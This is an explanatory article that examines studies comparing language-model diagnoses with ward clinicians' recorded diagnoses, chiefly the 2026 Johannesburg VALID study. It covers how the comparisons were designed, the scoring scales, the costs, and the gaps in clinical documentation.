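# Do Language Models Diagnose Hospital Patients Better than Ward Clinicians? The Evidence and Its Limits

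## Ward diagnoses, model diagnoses and how the two are compared

A large language model (LLM) is a general AI system that has learned from large amounts of text, and often images, and that answers written requests with text. When given a hospital patient's record and asked what is wrong, it names one or more diseases. Researchers have compared such answers with doctors' diagnoses since at least 2023, and the models did better in most of the recent comparisons. One of these is VALID, a 2026 study from Johannesburg that compared ten models' diagnoses with those clinicians had recorded on the wards. Readers can easily misread such results if they don't know how a hospital arrives at a diagnosis and how much researchers have to decide before they can call one diagnosis better than another.

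### How a ward arrives at a diagnosis

Mrs Adams, an invented patient, is 62 and comes to an emergency department after three days of breathlessness, cough and slight fever. A doctor takes her history, asking about her symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, and then examines her chest. Mrs Adams mentions that she flew home from abroad the week before, and the doctor writes that down. The doctor then makes a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions they consider possible, with pneumonia first, then heart failure, then pulmonary embolism (a blood clot stuck in the arteries of the lung). A chest X-ray shows a faint shadow. The doctor starts antibiotics and sends her to a medical ward with "pneumonia" in her notes.

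A ward clinician's working diagnosis is provisional. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a standard American account, describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and repeat. The information comes from the history, the physical examination, tests and the opinions of other clinicians. The working diagnosis may be a single condition or a list of possible ones. Clinicians need only be certain enough to choose a treatment sensibly, and the patient's response to it then becomes further evidence.

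Mrs Adams does not respond. On the third morning a senior doctor notices that her left calf is swollen and orders a CT scan, which shows the clot. The team puts her on blood thinners, and her discharge summary gives pulmonary embolism as the diagnosis. A ward diagnosis is one that the treating clinicians wrote in the record during ordinary care, so Mrs Adams has had two.

The ward's discharge diagnosis is usually better than the emergency department's earlier one. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) explain that ward staff have days rather than hours to assess a patient, so they can telephone the family doctor, wait for slow tests, consult other specialties and watch whether the patient improves. They add that a discharge diagnosis can still be wrong.

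Several clinicians of different seniority share the work of diagnosis. NHS England's *The Model Acute Pathway* (2026) sets out three tiers for English hospitals. A "competent" clinician should assess the patient fully within an hour of referral from the emergency department. A "senior" one, usually a registrar (a doctor well into specialist training), can make the diagnosis and decide on investigations. An "expert", normally a consultant (a fully trained specialist, called an attending physician in the US), should see every admitted patient within 6 hours by day or 14 hours overnight. A consultant should then lead a daily ward round, in which the team reviews its patients. The pattern was similar in the Swiss hospital that Ackfeld and colleagues studied, where residents (doctors in training) saw the emergency patients and discussed each case with a senior physician. The 44 physicians who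 took part were on average under 28 years old.

Hospitals often miss these standards. The Society for Acute Medicine's *Fewer than one in five acutely unwell patients first assessed* (2025) reports a British audit of more than 10,000 patients, over half of whom had waited more than 12 hours in an emergency department. Time is also short on the ward. The Royal College of Physicians' *Modern ward rounds* lists clarity about the diagnosis first among the purposes of a round, and advises that no round should run past 120 to 150 minutes without a break, because staff tire and think less well. *Time Spent on Medical Round Activities, Distance Walked, and Time-Motion* describes ten rounds observed at a hospital in Qatar, with a median of 14 patients each. For 14 patients, a 150-minute limit leaves under 11 minutes each for reviewing results, talking, examining, deciding and writing. The teams in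 Qatar spent about 12 minutes in direct contact with each patient, and their rounds averaged about four hours.

Junior doctors spend most of their time between rounds away from the bedside. *Use of a Real-Time Locating System to Assess Internal Medicine Resident Location* tracked American first-year residents and found that they spent 13.4% of their hospital time in patients' rooms.

### What a language model receives and returns

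The model receives information about the patient only through a prompt that researchers assemble. The prompt contains an instruction, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives, followed by material about the patient. Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 comparisons and found that this material was mainly basic personal details, complaints, medical history, examination findings and laboratory results. Many newer models also accept scans, though model companies limit the number and size of images.

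The model returns text in the form the prompt specifies, such as a main diagnosis and a differential, often with an explanation. The same prompt can produce a somewhat different answer on a second run because models normally generate text with some randomness.

In the usual design, the model gets one attempt at a diagnosis from a fixed file. It cannot ask Mrs Adams another question, look at her legs, or order a scan and wait for the result. If the emergency doctor did not examine her legs, the first day's notes won't mention her swollen calf, and the model will miss the clot unless it infers it from her flight. None of the 30 studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed used a model to diagnose patients in real time.

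### The five parts of a comparison

Suppose a model reads the notes and test results from Mrs Adams's first day and ranks pulmonary embolism as the most likely diagnosis, with pneumonia second. Whether it did better than the ward clinicians depends on the cases included, the ward diagnosis used for comparison, the reference diagnosis, who scores the answers and how they score them.

The cases are the patients whom the researchers include. If they take everyone admitted in a given month, they include many people whose illness was obvious from the start, and Mrs Adams barely affects the average. If they take only patients who had a CT scan, they select for people like her, whose doctors were unsure enough to order one. Many studies use no hospital sample. Of the 30 comparisons that Shan and colleagues list, 13 used records of patient visits. Most of the others used published case reports, which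 journals tend to print because the case was unusual, or cases that the researchers wrote themselves.

The comparator is the human performance that researchers measure the model against. For Mrs Adams, it could be the ward's entry on day one (pneumonia), its entry at discharge (pulmonary embolism), or the opinion of another doctor who reads her file a year later.

The reference diagnosis is the one counted as correct when the answers are scored. Researchers may take it from the discharge summary, from specialists who read the whole record, or, when a patient has died, from a post-mortem examination. This choice alone can decide the result. If the discharge summary supplies both the ward's diagnosis and the reference, the ward automatically gets full marks. If two specialists instead conclude that Mrs Adams had both a clot and a chest infection, her discharge diagnosis, which had looked right,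 is incomplete.

The scorer judges how well each answer matches the reference. If the model had written "pulmonary embolism with lung infarction" (death of the lung tissue beyond the clot), the scorer would have to decide whether the extra words made the answer better, worse or no different. The scorer may be a physician, ideally one who does not know which answers came from a model, or another language model.

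The final step is scoring, which turns the judgement into a number. Suppose the reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism and the model is compared with the ward's first-day entry. If only the leading diagnosis counts, the model scores 1 and the ward 0. If a correct diagnosis anywhere in the differential counts, both score 1, because the emergency doctor had listed pulmonary embolism third. If the model is compared with the discharge diagnosis instead, the two tie under either rule, and the model gets no credit for making the diagnosis two days earlier. Other scores run from 1 to 5, or grade how dangerous it would have been to treat the patient based on the answer. "Pneumonia" would do badly on a danger scale here, because antibiotics don't treat a pulmonary embolism.

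### Three kinds of human comparator

Headlines leave the comparator unclear more often than any of the other four parts. "Doctors" can mean the clinicians who treated the patient, physicians whom the researchers recruited to read the same chart, or physicians who answered a written vignette, a short case description prepared for the purpose.

Vignettes are the easiest to use because many doctors can answer the same case from the same text. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview model on six vignettes that 50 generalist physicians had already worked through in an earlier study. The cases had never been public, so they were very unlikely to be in the model's training data. A vignette can show whether a doctor or a model has the knowledge to solve a case once the relevant facts have been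 picked out and put in order. But someone who knew the answer has already done that work, and picking the relevant facts out of a long, untidy record or out of a confused patient at night is a large share of the job.

Brodeur and colleagues recruited two attending physicians to diagnose 79 emergency patients from the records of a Boston hospital, and had a model do the same. Because the physicians and the model work from the same file, this design compares how well they draw conclusions from the same information. But it also removes most of what makes a clinician's position different from a model's. The recruited physicians have never met the patient, cannot go back to check a finding, and are not responsible for what happens next. Doctors may perform differently on a ward than they do under those conditions.

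When models are compared with the diagnosis the treating clinicians recorded, the test is whether a model's answer is closer to the reference than what the hospital wrote down about its own patients, given its staffing, queues and note-keeping habits. This is the only comparator that concerns routine ward practice, because its diagnoses come from people doing routine ward work. However, clinicians in ordinary care don't write diagnoses to be graded. A consultant who writes "PE" (pulmonary embolism) has told her colleagues all they need, but a scorer who compares that with a model's full paragraph is measuring how people write notes as well as how they diagnose, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

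### How often hospital diagnoses are wrong or late

A model can improve on ward diagnosis only to the extent that clinicians make errors. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) give a good recent estimate of the error rate on general medical wards in Switzerland in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*. They reviewed the records of patients admitted to five hospitals in 2022, in random order, until they had found at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 had an error, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). The error harmed 43 of the 52, and five suffered major harm, meaning death, permanent disability or a threat to life. The most common problem, found in 40 of the 52, was that clinicians considered the right diagnosis too late or not at all.

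An error here meant a missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis. Two internists read each record separately, using a 13-item questionnaire called Safer Dx. On the last item, they rated whether there was such an opportunity on a scale from 1 to 7, and a rating of 5 or more counted as an error. The 15% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because both internists independently found an error in only 18 patients, about 5% of the total. Nearly all the other errors came from 48 records on which the internists first disagreed, then reached a decision in meetings with senior colleagues.

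Many of these errors were also delays, because the ward later reached the right diagnosis itself. One patient arrived with fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and when the patient got worse overnight they suspected a clot in the lung. By morning it was clear that the patient had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue fast, and needed emergency surgery. Marx and colleagues rightly count this as an error, but a comparison that graded only the final diagnosis would not count it. A model can also outscore the ward on a patient whom the ward diagnosed correctly, if the model's answer is fuller. The share of patients on whom a model "wins" is therefore a poor measure of the share whom the ward misdiagnosed.

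Rates vary with the method used. Ackfeld and colleagues found a discrepancy between the emergency and discharge diagnoses in 10.1% of 515 patients, leaving out conditions that nobody could reasonably have identified on arrival. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* (Leulseged, Bethencourt and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher rate, with discrepancies between clinicians' diagnoses and post-mortem tissue samples in 39.5% of 881 young children. The children came from seven sites in Africa and South Asia, including Soweto in Johannesburg. Every child in the sample had died, and the reference diagnosis drew on evidence that no treating doctor could have had. Neither the Swiss rates nor this one can be used as the error rate among living adults in a Johannesburg hospital.

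### Two opposed headlines

Readers can find confident claims both that language models diagnose better than doctors and that they do not. Brodeur and colleagues reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", a claim that covered both vignettes and emergency patients. Some of their own results do not support wording that strong. On the six unpublished vignettes, the model led physicians using ordinary reference tools by about 20 percentage points, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

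Shan and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of language models "still falls short of that of clinical professionals", and researchers in Munich had found in 2024 that the models they tested did worse than physicians. Shan's review mostly covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. It rated 20 of its 30 studies as at high risk of bias, chiefly because the cases already had known diagnoses. Nine of the 30 dealt with eye disease and only six with internal medicine, which treats patients like Mrs Adams.

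## The Johannesburg study of ten models and recorded ward diagnoses

VALID differs from most of the comparisons that Shan and colleagues reviewed because it used real inpatients and models that were new in 2025, and compared the models' diagnoses with those the treating clinicians had recorded. In *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) took 539 complete cases from a South African public hospital and had panels of expert clinicians settle the diagnosis in 300 of them. They then scored the diagnoses from ten models and the ward against the panels' answers, and every model had a higher average score than the ward.

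### The patients and their files

The patients had all stayed at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital in Soweto, a large public hospital that also takes difficult cases from smaller ones. About 80% were treated by internal medicine, and about 20% were children treated by paediatricians. The study was retrospective, using the records of past admissions, so no model's answer could affect anyone's care.

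Medical officers (qualified doctors who are not specialists) compiled each case from the hospital's records, according to *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about the scoring. Each case contained the admission notes, clinical reports, vital signs such as blood pressure, laboratory results, scans, and the radiologists' reports on them. The officers also recorded the ward diagnosis, which had three parts: a primary diagnosis, any secondary diagnoses, and the differential. For Mrs Adams, these might be pulmonary embolism, a chest infection, and the emergency doctor's original list.

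The 300 cases that went to the panels had a median of 91 images each, and the largest had 1,272. A chest X-ray produces one or two images, while a CT or MRI scan usually produces dozens or hundreds, which suggests that most of these patients had at least one CT or MRI scan. A group of patients who needed such scans probably includes fewer easy diagnoses than a month's admissions would.

The hospital's files have never been public, so the models are very unlikely to have seen these patients' records in training, whereas they may have seen published case reports.

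### Two ways of choosing cases for the panels

Specialists' time is expensive, so the team could afford panel reviews for only 300 of the 539 cases. Two internal medicine physicians, or two paediatricians if the patient was a child, read each file independently and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis. They also recorded whether they agreed with the ward's diagnosis.

The team chose 139 of the 300 cases more or less at random and called them the Balanced subset. It chose the other 161, the Discordant subset, because the models and the ward disagreed about them. To find these, the team scored the models' answers as if the ward diagnosis were correct, ranked the cases by safety score, and sent the panels the cases where all the models tested had done badly.

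That is a sensible way to look for mistakes, because if several models from different companies all reject the ward's diagnosis, the ward may have been wrong. But the models may also share an error, or the case may be so unclear that no two answers match. The panels had to work out which explanation was right, and their conclusions affect how to interpret every average that mixes the two subsets.

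### Ten models, one attempt each

The ten models came from four companies. OpenAI's were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini. Google's were Gemini 3 Pro (preview), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's were Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and xAI's was Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. The team included small, cheap models alongside the companies' most capable ones to find out whether a hospital with little money could use the cheap ones.

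Every model received the same instructions and file, and had one attempt at each case. The models had no web search or other tools and saw no worked examples. For each case, they had to return a primary diagnosis, secondary diagnoses, a differential for the time of admission, and their reasoning.

The team used default settings for nine of the models but ran GPT-5.1 at its highest level of reasoning effort, which lets a model work for longer before it answers. GPT-5.1 scored highest by a small margin, some of which may come from this setting. The other nine models also beat the ward diagnoses, so the setting does not change that comparison. The researchers note that prompts tuned to each model, or several rounds of reasoning, might have produced different scores.

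### Four scales and two composite scores

Each answer received up to four marks from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The expert panels marked a few hundred answers. An LLM Jury of three language models marked the rest, because ten models and 300 cases required more than 10,000 marks.

The diagnosis scale measures how well the combined primary and secondary diagnoses match the panel's. The team combined them because models sometimes named the same diseases as the panel in the opposite order. If the panel had put Mrs Adams's clot first and her chest infection second, a model that reversed them would score the same. This is lenient towards answers that put the urgent problem second, whether they come from a model or the ward.

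The differential scale compares the list of possible diagnoses at admission with the panel's list. An answer loses marks for leaving out conditions on the panel's list and for adding conditions that are not on it.

The reasoning scale measures how closely an explanation matches the panel's, including the findings that favour the chosen disease over the alternatives. The ward clinicians have no score on this scale because the record did not contain their reasoning.

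The safety scale rates how safe it would be to treat the patient according to the graded diagnosis if the panel's diagnosis were the true one. A mark of 5 means minimal risk. A mark of 2 means that major harm is probable, such as organ damage or a dangerous delay, and a mark of 1 means that the wrong treatment could kill the patient or cause severe permanent damage. The panels and jury originally gave higher marks for greater risk, and the team subtracted each mark from 6 so that a high number would be good on all four scales.

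One of the study's cases shows what earned full marks for reasoning. A patient with HIV had newly developed jaundice (yellowing of the skin and eyes). The panel diagnosed acute hepatitis B, with HIV as the secondary diagnosis, because the illness had come on suddenly, the liver was enlarged, blood tests showed an active infection and damaged liver cells, and the ultrasound showed nothing long-standing. A model came to the same conclusion from much the same evidence. It added that the patient had just restarted HIV treatment, and that the recovering immune system might have set off the flare. The panel gave the model's reasoning a 5, the highest score.

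The other patient had had a stroke. The panel used the pattern of weakness and the loss of speech to place the blockage in the left middle cerebral artery. The model correctly identified an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked vessel) but did not name the artery, and its explanation also got a 5. So a top mark means the panel found the explanation good enough, even if it was less precise than the panel's own.

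The team combined the scales into two composite scores whose weights it had fixed in advance. S4 uses all four scales and can only rank the models against one another:

S4 = 0.30 × diagnosis + 0.10 × differential + 0.30 × reasoning + 0.30 × safety

S3 leaves out reasoning so that the ward can have a score too:

S3 = 0.40 × diagnosis + 0.20 × differential + 0.40 × safety

GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36 for diagnosis, 3.04 for its differentials and 3.50 for safety. Its S3 is therefore 0.40 × 3.36 + 0.20 × 3.04 + 0.40 × 3.50 = 3.35. The ward averaged 2.72, 1.99 and 2.54 on the same measures, which gives an S3 of 2.50.

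### What the ten models and the ward scored

The table gives the jury's raw averages, using the cases for which each model returned an answer.

| | Diagnosis | Differential | Safety | S3, all cases | S3, Balanced | S3, Discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 3.04 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 2.82 | 3.40 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 3.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.29 | 2.64 | 3.43 | 3.22 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
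| GPT-5 Mini | 3.17 | 2.92 | 3.34 | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.12 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.32 | 3.19 | 3.30 | 3.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.24 | 2.71 | 3.33 | 3.17 | 3.24 | 3.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 2.98 | 2.56 | 3.06 | 2.93 | 3.03 | 2.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.96 | 2.48 | 3.10 | 2.92 | 3.03 | 2.83 |
| o4-mini | 2.96 | 2.47 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 2.95 | 2.81 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.91 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.71 |
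| Ward | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 2.39 |

The first six models form an upper group and the other four a lower group. The differences between the two groups, and between the lower group and the ward, are statistically significant at the 95% level. The order within each group means little. On S4, GPT-5.1 again came first with 3.41, and o4-mini and Claude 4.1 Opus tied for last with 2.92.

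The ward would come last under any choice of weights in S3, because every model beat it on diagnosis, on the differential and on safety. The same is true within each subset.

The weights affect how large the lead looks. Safety contributes 0.38 of GPT-5.1's 0.85-point lead over the ward, diagnosis 0.26 and the differential 0.21. Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the lowest S3 of the ten models, leads by 0.37, of which diagnosis contributes only 0.08. On the diagnosis scale itself, it was less than a fifth of a point ahead of the ward. The differential is the ward's weakest scale, and also the one on which a hurried doctor loses most by writing down two possibilities instead of five.

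The safety result is not a second, independent win. Rouillard and colleagues found that the diagnosis and safety marks rose and fell together, whether panels or the jury did the marking, as one would expect, since treating the wrong disease is usually dangerous. This means that 80% of S3 comes from two scales that measure much the same thing.

The ward's average of 2.50 out of 5 partly reflects harsh marking by the jury, which scored about one point lower than the human panels did. When the team adjusted the jury's marks to match the panels', GPT-5.1's S3 rose to 4.01, the lowest model's to 3.76 and the ward's to 3.57. The order stayed the same, but GPT-5.1's lead over the ward fell from 0.85 to 0.44. Part of that drop is an artefact, because raising every score towards the maximum of 5 also squeezes the scores together. The ranking is therefore much more certain than the size of the models'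 lead.

Missing answers don't explain the result either. On the 195 cases that all ten models answered, the models averaged 3.08 and the ward 2.50.

### Why the Balanced cases matter more

The 139 Balanced cases are the most relevant to a hospital that wants to know how models would compare with its recorded diagnoses on ordinary patients. On these cases, the ten models averaged 3.20 and the ward diagnoses 2.63. The adjusted averages were about 3.95 and 3.65.

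No one can answer that question from the Discordant cases because of how the team picked them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and the ward diagnosis is wrong for 100 of them. Models disagree strongly with the ward on 80 of those 100, and also on 80 of the 900 patients whom the ward got right. A researcher who studies only those 160 patients will find the ward wrong on half of them, although its error rate across all patients is one in ten.

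In VALID, the selection of cases had little effect on the models' average lead, which was 0.57 points on the Balanced cases and 0.62 on the Discordant ones. The ward scored 0.24 points lower on the Discordant cases than on the Balanced ones, and the models scored 0.19 lower on average, which suggests that many of the Discordant patients were hard to diagnose.

The researchers argue that the panels must have sided with the models more often than with the ward, because the ward's score fell further than the models'. This argument is weak because the gap widened by only 0.05 points, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus fell at least as far as the ward's. The models' lead on the Discordant cases is better evidence that the panels tended to side with them. If the panels had mostly backed the ward, the ward would have scored higher than the models.

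A lead of 0.57 points is about what would result if the models scored one mark higher than the ward on all three scales for 57 patients in every 100, and the same as the ward for the rest. That is a real difference in the quality of what ends up in the record, but it doesn't show how many of those patients the ward would have treated wrongly.

The Balanced result is also limited because it comes from 139 patients at a single hospital, most of whom probably had a CT or MRI scan. It depends on the same panels and jury as the rest of the study. Choosing patients at random protects against cherry-picking, but it doesn't correct a faulty reference diagnosis or scoring that favors full answers over short ones.

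### Case-by-case wins and disagreements with the ward

The team also compared each model's S3 with the ward's for each patient, because an average can hide how often one scored higher than the other. GPT-5.1 scored higher than the ward in at least 79% of cases and lower in at most 18%, with a few ties. The weakest model on this measure scored higher than the ward in 62% of cases.

GPT-5.1 won about 228 of the 288 cases it answered (79%). Rouillard and colleagues report that the panels disagreed with the ward diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases and agreed with it in 163. Even if GPT-5.1 won all 137, it must have won about 90 more in which two specialists had read the whole file and agreed with the ward.

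In those 90 or so cases, GPT-5.1 may have listed a secondary disease that the ward left out, been more specific, or written a differential closer to the panel's. Some of this is useful to the next doctor who reads the file. But such wins are very different from catching a missed clot, even though both count equally toward the win rate.

Nobody can work out from the 137 disagreements how often doctors at Baragwanath misdiagnose their patients. The disagreements make up 46% of the cases, about three times the 15% error rate that Marx and colleagues found on Swiss medical wards. But the team picked 161 of the 300 cases because the ward's diagnosis looked doubtful, and the published figure doesn't separate these from the Balanced cases. The panels also didn't have to find a missed opportunity before disagreeing with the ward, whereas the Swiss reviewers did.

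Rouillard and colleagues compared each panel's verdict with the models' safety scores, which had been calculated by taking the ward's diagnosis as correct. The lower the models' average score, the more likely the panel was to reject the ward's diagnosis, and the relationship was nearly linear. So when several models disagree with the notes, that is some evidence that the notes are wrong. A hospital could use this to decide which files a senior doctor should reread, without letting any model make the diagnosis.

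### What a diagnosis cost

Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text or of an image that the model processes. The most expensive of the ten models, Claude 4.1 Opus, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens when the team used it. Grok 4.1 cost $0.20 and $0.50. Claude 4.1 Opus scored lower than Grok 4.1, though its output tokens cost 150 times as much.

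A hospital's cost per patient depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token. Gemini 3 Pro split each image into far more tokens than the other models did and was the most expensive per case. Medical Brief's *SA doctors beaten by AI in hospital study* gives the range as 1 to 50 US cents per case. GPT-5 Mini cost about 2 cents per case and scored within 5% of GPT-5.1. Grok 4.1 cost about 1 cent, roughly a fifteenth of GPT-5.1's cost, and scored within 13% of it. The 1-cent figure is partly a guess, because the team had no exact token counts for Grok and used an average from other models.

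Four of the ten models are worth considering on score and cost per case: Grok 4.1, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, from cheapest to most expensive. Each of the other six scored lower and cost more than at least one of these four. A hospital with a tight budget would presumably start with GPT-5 Mini, since the best model costs several times as much and scores 0.16 points higher on S3.

The researchers compare these prices with the cost of a two-doctor expert panel, which was about $40 a case in their study. At Nigerian public-sector salaries, which they put at about $1,200 a year, the panel would cost closer to $2 a case. Even then, the most expensive model would cost a quarter as much as the panel.

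This is a fair comparison between two ways of reading a finished file, but a poor guide to what a hospital would save. By the time a model or a panel sees the file, someone has already questioned and examined the patient, taken blood, run the scanner and written the radiology report, and the hospital has paid for all of it. In VALID, medical officers then put the file in order. The few cents for running the model are added to those costs, and a doctor would also have to spend time reading the model's answer and deciding whether to believe it. VALID measured none of this. The prices do show that the fee for running a model would not be the main obstacle, even for a poor hospital.

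### How the researchers read their results

The researchers write that the comparison does not imply that clinicians underperformed, although Medical Brief ran the headline "SA doctors beaten by AI". In their view, the ward diagnoses show what doctors in a busy public hospital produce when they are short of time, receive information in pieces and have little opportunity to write things down. They see this as the standard that an AI tool has to improve on.

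The data support them on the main point, because the scores can't distinguish a disease the doctor missed from one the doctor recognised and noted in two words. For the same reason, VALID can't show that the clinicians did well either.

The researchers go further than their evidence when they rule out superficial pattern-matching. They base this conclusion on the models' marks for diagnosis and reasoning, which were closely correlated (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match) and never differed by three points or more. But a model that had merely recognised a familiar pattern could still write a good textbook justification for its diagnosis, and the justification would tend to be right whenever the diagnosis was. The correlation shows that the explanations fit the answers, but it is weak evidence of how the models reached those answers.

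The VALID paper also suggests that models could be a highly cost-effective "force multiplier" for hospitals with few specialists, as long as doctors supervise them. That may well be true, but no doctor in VALID used a model. The study compared two sets of answers and did not test how a ward team would have acted on the better set.

Bassett, the lead author and a professor of AI at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), was more enthusiastic in the press. He told reporters that "we are entering the era of cheap, good-quality (AI) diagnosis", according to Medical Brief. His university has been more reserved. In an article for the Wits health faculty, *The role of researchers in defining the future of AI for Africa*, Amato writes that the results still need careful clinical validation and do not remove the need for doctors. She appears to mean VALID, though she does not name it and describes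 the work partly as research on a virus and breast cancer.

### The August version and newer models

The team first published VALID in April 2026 and submitted a revised version to the journal *JMIR AI* on 17 August, with a new title and a rewritten abstract. The main result is the same. Bassett and colleagues now say that the models beat the recorded ward diagnoses in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, and that every model's average was above the ward's with a bootstrap probability of more than 99.9%.

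A bootstrap tests how much a result depends on which patients were in the sample. A computer draws 300 cases at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the averages, and repeats the process many times. If the models stay ahead in practically every draw, a few odd patients can't have produced the lead. The 99.9% therefore covers only luck in the sample, not whether the panels were right, the jury marked fairly or another hospital would get the same result.

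The new title is in one respect worse than the old one. It describes a comparison of models "versus physicians", while the abstract correctly refers to recorded routine ward diagnoses. Readers who see only the title will think that doctors and models worked through the same cases side by side, which did not happen.

All four companies have released newer models since the team ran its tests, so a hospital choosing a model in December 2026 would probably not pick any of the ones tested. Newer models would probably do at least as well on the same files, but nobody has published such a test. The team could run one with little risk that the models had already seen the answers, because the files are private.

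A repeat of that kind would still give each model a complete file, whereas ward clinicians get information in stages and have to act in between. The Gates Foundation's *Wits Health Consortium (Pty) Ltd* (2025) records an October 2025 grant of $1,071,910 to a body linked to the university, for testing diagnostic AI on realistic cases that unfold in sequence. The foundation also funded VALID, but it is unclear from the grant record whether the new work will use the same hospital or patients.

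## Clinical judgement that ward notes do not record

In VALID, the jury could mark the ward's clinicians only on what they had written down. If a doctor considered a disease and ruled it out without recording this, the jury could not give credit for it. A model writes out whatever it is prompted to include, while a busy doctor often leaves some of it out. VALID did not measure how much the doctors at Baragwanath left out, but studies from other hospitals suggest that doctors generally omit a good deal. VALID's scores allow a rough estimate of how much such omissions lowered the ward's marks.

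### What clinicians write notes for

Mrs Adams's emergency doctor listed three possible conditions. Suppose the doctor had written only "pneumonia, start antibiotics". That would have been enough for the nurse giving the drugs. The doctor might still have considered a blood clot, judged it less likely than an infection and planned to look again in the morning, but someone reading the file a year later could not tell whether the doctor had thought of a clot.

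Clinicians write notes mainly to tell the next shift the plan. Notes are also legal records, which a court may read if something goes wrong, and in many hospitals what the hospital is paid depends on them. *From Free-Form to Framework* (Smith, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the US agency running Medicare and Medicaid changed its rules for emergency visits in 2023. Payment now depends mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were, and no longer on how much history and examination the note contains. The Dallas hospital in the study redesigned its note form to match.

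Billing and coding rules can affect a doctor's choice of words. In the UK, the clerks who turn notes into standard disease codes can code a diagnosis marked "probable" but not one marked "likely" or "query", according to Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021) in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*.

Writing more in ward notes leaves clinicians less time for other work. In *Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists*, Kotwal, Klimpl and colleagues (2019) report that American hospitalists (doctors who treat only inpatients) already spend about a quarter of their time on documentation. They still regard a thoughtful note as a professional duty, because it passes one clinician's reasoning on to the others.

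Doctors would find some of their reasoning hard to write down even with unlimited time. *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records* points out that diagnostic reasoning becomes automatic with experience, and doctors become less conscious of it. The senior doctor who saw Mrs Adams's swollen calf and ordered a scan may never have gone through a list of alternatives, in which case she would have had to construct one if asked for it afterwards.

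### How often notes contain a differential, doubts or reasons

Chen and colleagues studied how junior doctors at the Royal London Hospital record a working diagnosis. They collected every admission form that the acute medical team completed in March 2019 and analysed 850 of them, written by 71 doctors below consultant grade. The form had a free-text field headed "working diagnosis".

Of the 850 entries, 420 gave a single diagnosis. The doctor expressed no uncertainty in 309 of those (74%), and did not describe a diagnosis as definite, confirmed or excluded in any of them. The other 430 entries gave several diagnoses, and the doctor expressed some doubt in 346 of them. So 393 of the 850 entries (46%) gave no sign of how sure the doctor was.

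At most half of the entries can have contained a differential, because some of the 430 entries with several diagnoses listed diseases that the patient had at the same time, rather than alternatives. Some of the 420 entries with a single diagnosis were probably obvious cases. Chen and colleagues could not check this, because they could not link the entries to the patients' final diagnoses.

American teaching hospitals do somewhat better, though their admission notes are longer and residents know that senior doctors will read them. Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, had clinicians grade 1,397 admission notes by internal medicine residents in New York and Cincinnati. For the differential diagnosis, 51% of the notes got the top mark, which required specific diseases in an explicit order of priority, and 22% got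 the lowest, which meant roughly that the resident had named fewer than two diseases. 47% of the notes got the top mark for explaining the reasoning.

These shares varied a lot, even within one institution. In New York, 62% of the notes from 2020 and 2021 got the top mark for the differential, but only 35% of those from late 2023 did. No single figure from this study is a reliable estimate of the normal rate, least of all for a crowded public hospital in Soweto.

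Smith and colleagues provide the best evidence that the form affects what doctors record. They reviewed 641 charts by senior emergency residents, some from before the hospital introduced a new note template and some from after, when using it was optional. In 2022, before the change, 31.5% of charts contained an interpretation of any laboratory result. In charts that used the template, which prompted residents for an interpretation, the share was 63.6%. Residents who recorded no interpretation had probably formed one in most cases and not written it down, since they had ordered the tests.

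The template had no specific prompt for a differential. Residents who used it listed one in 67% of charts, as often as before, while residents who kept their own templates listed one in 83%. Lectures on documentation during the same period may explain that rise, or the residents who declined the template may have been more careful writers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its reviewers differed widely in how generously they scored. Still, the pattern is consistent with doctors mostly writing what a form prompts them to write. In VALID, the models and the expert panels had to supply a differential, whereas the ward's lists came from ordinary notes.

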